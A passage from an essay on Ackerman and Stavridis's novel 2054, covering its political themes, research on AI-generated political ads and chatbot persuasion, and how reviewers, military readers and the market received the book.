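Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 strongly influenced the novel's passages on civil conflict, but he could not remember whether he and Ackerman had written them before or after it. Ackerman thought that when the attack happened they had been in the middle of describing how the situation in Washington falls apart. A Goodreads reviewer suspected that the two had simply moved old headlines forward by thirty-three years.

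Ackerman and Stavridis draw more on their own experience in their treatment of the soldiers. Ackerman told Military.com that American troops have political opinions but keep a kind of *omertà*, or code of silence, about them. He said that people who had to choose a side in the Civil War of the 1860s found it horrible, and he expects that nobody in uniform would be gleeful about such a choice. Stavridis likes that the military is not the villain of the novel and has to deal with a division that civilians made.

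Stavridis told Tufts Now that the Truthers unite the extremes of the two old parties, while the Dreamers come from what is now the political centre. The Dreamers are the party that doctors the footage and keeps a president in office for a third term. Stavridis has argued for years that America needs a new centre party, and he repeated this to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in 2026. The novel shows how such a party could go wrong if it formed around one man.

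That long hold on power may explain the drift to war better than the quarrel over facts does. In *How Civil Wars Start* (2022), the political scientist Barbara Walter argues that countries are most at risk of civil war when they are partly democratic and partly authoritarian, and when their parties form around identity. The America of 2054 fits at least the first description before Slake alters any footage.

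Campaigns in the November 2026 midterm elections spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) cites a count of 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 per cent of which did not disclose it. Some were harmless substitutes for stock footage, but one showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas giving a speech the candidate never gave.

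Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025) found that a faked video of a politician fooled people about as often as the same invented scandal did in text or audio. Conversations with chatbots may be more persuasive. In Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), chatbots argued with voters before the 2024 presidential election. One that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about a point and a half towards him. These effects are modest, though larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

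The same method can also correct false beliefs. Stavridis suggested to the Carnegie Council that AI might become a fact checker, then asked who would write the algorithm. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that responded to the evidence they gave for it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Slake's methods look old-fashioned by comparison, because she controls what everybody sees, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's doubts separately, whether to correct or mislead them.

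Ackerman and Stavridis consider *2054* a hopeful book. Ackerman told NPR that institutions are the fundamental technology on which America was built, and that in the novel they "metabolize change". This is hard to reconcile with the ending that readers describe, in which Sarah Hunt brings peace by influencing people's dreams. That would mean peace depends on a machine calming voters in their sleep more than on the courts or Congress.

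The next book makes the recovery look temporary. Penguin Random House describes an America that has been through "a series of civil wars" by 2084. Much of Florida, which Stavridis called "the independent Republic of Florida" in interviews in 2026, is under water. Florida begins the climate war on the side of the countries attacking the United States and, according to Zacks, ends it fighting alongside the Americans. In 2024, however, Stavridis had told Peter Bergen that he did not expect the country's current divisions to lead to a shooting civil war.

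## How reviewers and security readers received it

Caltrider, who reviewed *2054* more than six months before publication, wrote that the centre of the action had moved from the South China Sea in *2034* to Capitol Hill, and that the larger role of technology made the sequel feel more like science fiction. Ackerman and Stavridis had planned this change. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the trilogy changes genre as it moves away from the present, and that he and Stavridis were asking readers to change with it, which some were not happy to do.

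### As a thriller

Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews, trade magazines that review books early for shops and libraries, disagreed about the novel. Publishers Weekly called it a "top-shelf thriller" and "genuinely chilling", and liked its spread across many characters and countries. Kirkus thought the prologue would stop all but the geekiest readers. It objected more seriously to the stakes, which it found "mushier" than the millions of lives plainly at risk in *2034*, and so harder to build a thriller around. The reviewer described the last pages with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper, and called the book "A game effort at a tough theme."

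The reviewer has a point, though a dead president and a looming civil war are serious stakes. Anyone can picture a burning city and want to prevent it, but it is harder to know what to fear from the singularity, which might be a catastrophe or, as in the ending that readers describe, a rescue.

Mal Warwick on Books gave the novel three stars out of five. The reviewer found it suspenseful from beginning to end but clearly preferred *2034*, and warned that readers would have to pay attention to keep the characters straight. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that he and Ackerman had kept each book to about five principal characters because they didn't want to write another *War and Peace*, with a family tree at the front.

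Newspapers seem to have been kinder, but the evidence here comes from the publisher. Penguin's paperback page quotes Jake Kerridge of the *Daily Telegraph*, who enjoyed the book's "dry wit" and found it satisfying both as a chilling vision and as a beach read. It also quotes James Crabtree, who reviewed the novel for the *Financial Times* and thought its future "frighteningly plausible". In the passage quoted from the *New York Times*, the novelist Hari Kunzru says that this kind of fiction can produce awe at the complexity of global networks, and that both novels are designed to give readers a spark of recognition, but the passage doesn't show whether he thought they succeeded. Publishers pick such extracts to sell books, so any reservations the three men had would not appear.

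Some of the praise is weaker than it looks. The American publisher, Penguin Random House, has a page for the novel that quotes *New Scientist* as saying it "sounds thrilling" and deserves a good chunk of reading time, which suggests that the writer had not yet read it. The same page quotes Michael Hainey of *AirMail*, who called the book one part Crichton and one part Clancy, though Stavridis strongly dislikes comparisons with Clancy.

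Ordinary readers were lukewarm about *2054*. On StoryGraph, a site where readers rate books and answer set questions about them, its average rating in April 2025 was 3.29 out of 5, from 176 reviews. Readers disagreed with Ackerman and Stavridis most about the characters. Ackerman calls the novels character-driven, as did Caltrider, but only 4 per cent of StoryGraph respondents said that characters drive *2054*, while 62 per cent said the plot does and most of the others chose a mixture. About half saw no strong character development, and about a quarter saw some. Ackerman and Stavridis also consider the book hopeful, but 9 per cent of respondents chose "hopeful" to describe its mood and 35 per cent chose "dark". The respondents were a small, self-selected group, but a gap of 62 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

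They did like the mix of characters, which 70 per cent considered diverse. Nikolas Gvosdev, a Carnegie Council host, also praised it. He said that fictional officers and diplomats too often come from the north-eastern United States, with an occasional southerner, and he was glad to meet senior officials with family roots in Asia and Latin America.

### The unexplained weapon

Kirkus also complained that if the singularity is supposed to be the ultimate threat to humanity, the novel doesn't make this convincing. Its plot summary could only ask what caused the president's death, whether computer code inflamed his aorta or some unknown party edited his genes remotely. Mal Warwick on Books found it unclear how anyone could edit genes at a great distance and whether a human being or an AI ordered the killing, and said this lack of clarity lessens the story's impact.

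Ackerman and Stavridis think a novel about the future should not stop to explain its technology. They said this to describe their method, not to answer critics, but it is a defence of sorts. At the Carnegie Council, Stavridis gave the example of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a novel about an artificial companion for a sick girl, set in a world much like ours. Few readers mind that Ishiguro says almost nothing about how Klara works.

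The defence answers the first of Mal Warwick's difficulties better than the second. Klara narrates her own story, so readers always know what she wants even though they don't know how her mind works. In *2054* the killer's identity and purpose are the mystery, so readers expect an answer. Ackerman's comparison with baking bread in a historical novel has the same weakness, because it justifies leaving out how a technology works but not who the killer is.

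Publishers Weekly saw the uncertainty as a strength, admiring the portrait of a world facing a powerful technology "it doesn't fully understand". Readers who share the characters' confusion may well find the book more frightening. But that confusion makes the book less useful as a warning about AI, because the right defence depends on who or what the killer is.

Several readers were struck more by the novel's likeness to the present than by its future. Kerridge wrote that the book tells us more about the present than the future. Tatiana Serafin, Gvosdev's co-host, said that much of it felt like today and that the government's manipulation of the news made her anxious. Stavridis says people keep telling him "This stuff is already happening," and he replies that he hopes the book stays on the fiction bestseller list. These people presumably mean the politics and propaganda, since the remote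 editing of a president's genes is still fiction.

### Soldiers and strategists

The military readers paid little attention to the technology. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, reviewed the novel for the Cipher Brief, a national security website. Votel doesn't usually read fiction, but he thought *2054* was worth reading because its story is so close to a future that worries him. He read it as an allegory about the country, in which uncontrolled growth in biotechnology and AI and a collapse of trust in the constitutional system make each other worse. He found the conclusion "surprisingly human" and decided that the real secret weapon is character, the qualities that lead people to do the right thing at the right time. The book left him hopeful and reminded him that "we are ultimately the masters of our destiny."

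Votel's advice to rely on people of high character is an odd lesson to draw if peace comes from Sarah Hunt's influence over people's dreams. He may mean the living characters who behave well under pressure, or he may mean that the new power turned out to belong to a decent person, in which case the country was lucky. His advice is sensible for choosing generals but gives little guidance on what to do about a machine.

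J. D. Kristenson, who spent 25 years in the Navy, reviewed the novel for *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, whose board Stavridis once chaired. Kristenson wrote that it could almost be a sequel to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and that recent progress in AI suggested an even faster schedule than Kurzweil's. He mentioned details that other reviewers left out, such as the twin pandemics of the late 2030s and the economic collapses that weakened the country before Castro's death. He thought the authors' experience "really shines" in the politics, where they trace failed coups from the Reichstag in 1933 through Moscow in 1991 to the Capitol in 2021. The Reichstag is a strange example of a failed coup, because Hitler was already chancellor in 1933 and succeeded in using the fire there to seize more power.

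Kristenson ends by saying that Americans may not yet have to choose between the novel's two camps, but that the choice "is coming". Caltrider likewise calls the book a "soberingly cleareyed forecast" of how a second civil war might begin. Kristenson and Caltrider, two of the novel's most sympathetic readers, both took its civil war as a prediction, although Ackerman and Stavridis insist that they write cautionary fiction, not predictions.

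Gvosdev, who has worked at the Naval War College, was more interested in the novel's geography. After spending part of that day in strategy meetings, he complained that people talk about the rise of the global South while still imagining a Euro-Atlantic world "with a few extra add-ons". In *2054*, he said, the countries that matter have moved south and east. When he asked whether the United States was organised for such a shift, Stavridis said it was not, because every attempt to turn towards the Pacific ends with a crisis that drags Washington back to Europe or the Middle East. Ackerman and Stavridis hoped the novel would start conversations like this, though Gvosdev and Stavridis could easily have had this one without it.

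The strongest endorsement came in October 2026 from Matt Gallagher, a novelist and former Army officer who is writer-in-residence at the US Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict. He chose eight books about future wars for *Imagine and Adapt* (2026) and called the trilogy "the gold standard of the genre". His views are his own, not the Air Force's. In his one paragraph on the three novels, he praises their everyday characters and the authors' military careers but does not mention AI. For a book about relying too much on AI, he recommends N. K. Jemisin's *Emergency Skin* or P. W. Singer and August Cole's *Burn-In*.

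Most of these readers move in the same professional circles as the authors, and some know them. Votel discloses that he first met Stavridis while visiting Southern Command as a newly promoted one-star officer, and later hosted both authors to talk about *2034* at Business Executives for National Security, which he then led. Their careers make these readers good judges of how a general or a White House aide would behave in a crisis, but none of them writes as an expert on AI. They are also inclined to like a book in which, as Stavridis puts it, the military is not the bad guy.

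### Sales and influence

*2054* seems to have had a quieter start than *2034*, which entered two New York Times bestseller lists at number six, according to Janklow & Nesbit (2021), Ackerman's literary agency. The sequel went on sale on a Tuesday and was not among the fifteen titles in *New York Times Hardcover Fiction Bestsellers* (2024) for the week ending that Saturday. Gabriel García Márquez's posthumous *Until August*, published in English the same day, took the last place. *2054* did not make the next week's list either. Janklow & Nesbit (2024) announced only that NPR had made it Book of the Day on 18 March, and called only *2034* a bestseller. Penguin Random House's Canadian page calls Ackerman a New York Times bestselling author, but the first novel is enough to justify that.

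These lists rank hardcovers without giving sales totals, so a book can miss them and still sell steadily. By June 2026, almost 5,000 people on Goodreads had marked *2054* as a book they wanted to read, and another 716 said they were reading it, though some of them had probably given up, since the book had been out for more than two years.

It is much harder to tell whether the book influenced anyone in government. American University's review of *2034* identifies attracting policymakers in particular as the difficulty for the whole genre. Singer, who wrote the war novel *Ghost Fleet* with Cole, argues that people will sooner read an engrossing story than a white paper. He may be right, but officials can enjoy a novel without changing their policies. John Nagl, a retired Army officer, wrote in *Joint Force Quarterly* that every American officer should read *2034*, but even he doubted that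 the country's cyber defences were as weak as the plot requires.

Fiction occasionally influences people in government. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into the computer that controls American nuclear missiles, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. In 2023 Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue system, not long before he signed an executive order on AI.

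No reviewer of *2054* tells a story like these or names an official who changed a decision because of the book. None mentions a wargame based on its plot or an AI safety researcher who has used it. Gallagher's list comes from an institution that teaches future officers, but the cadet favourites he singles out are *Emergency Skin*, which is assigned reading, and Mick Ryan's *White Sun War*, about a campaign for Taiwan. He recommends Ackerman and Stavridis's trilogy to any "thinking reader" but doesn't say whether his cadets have read it.
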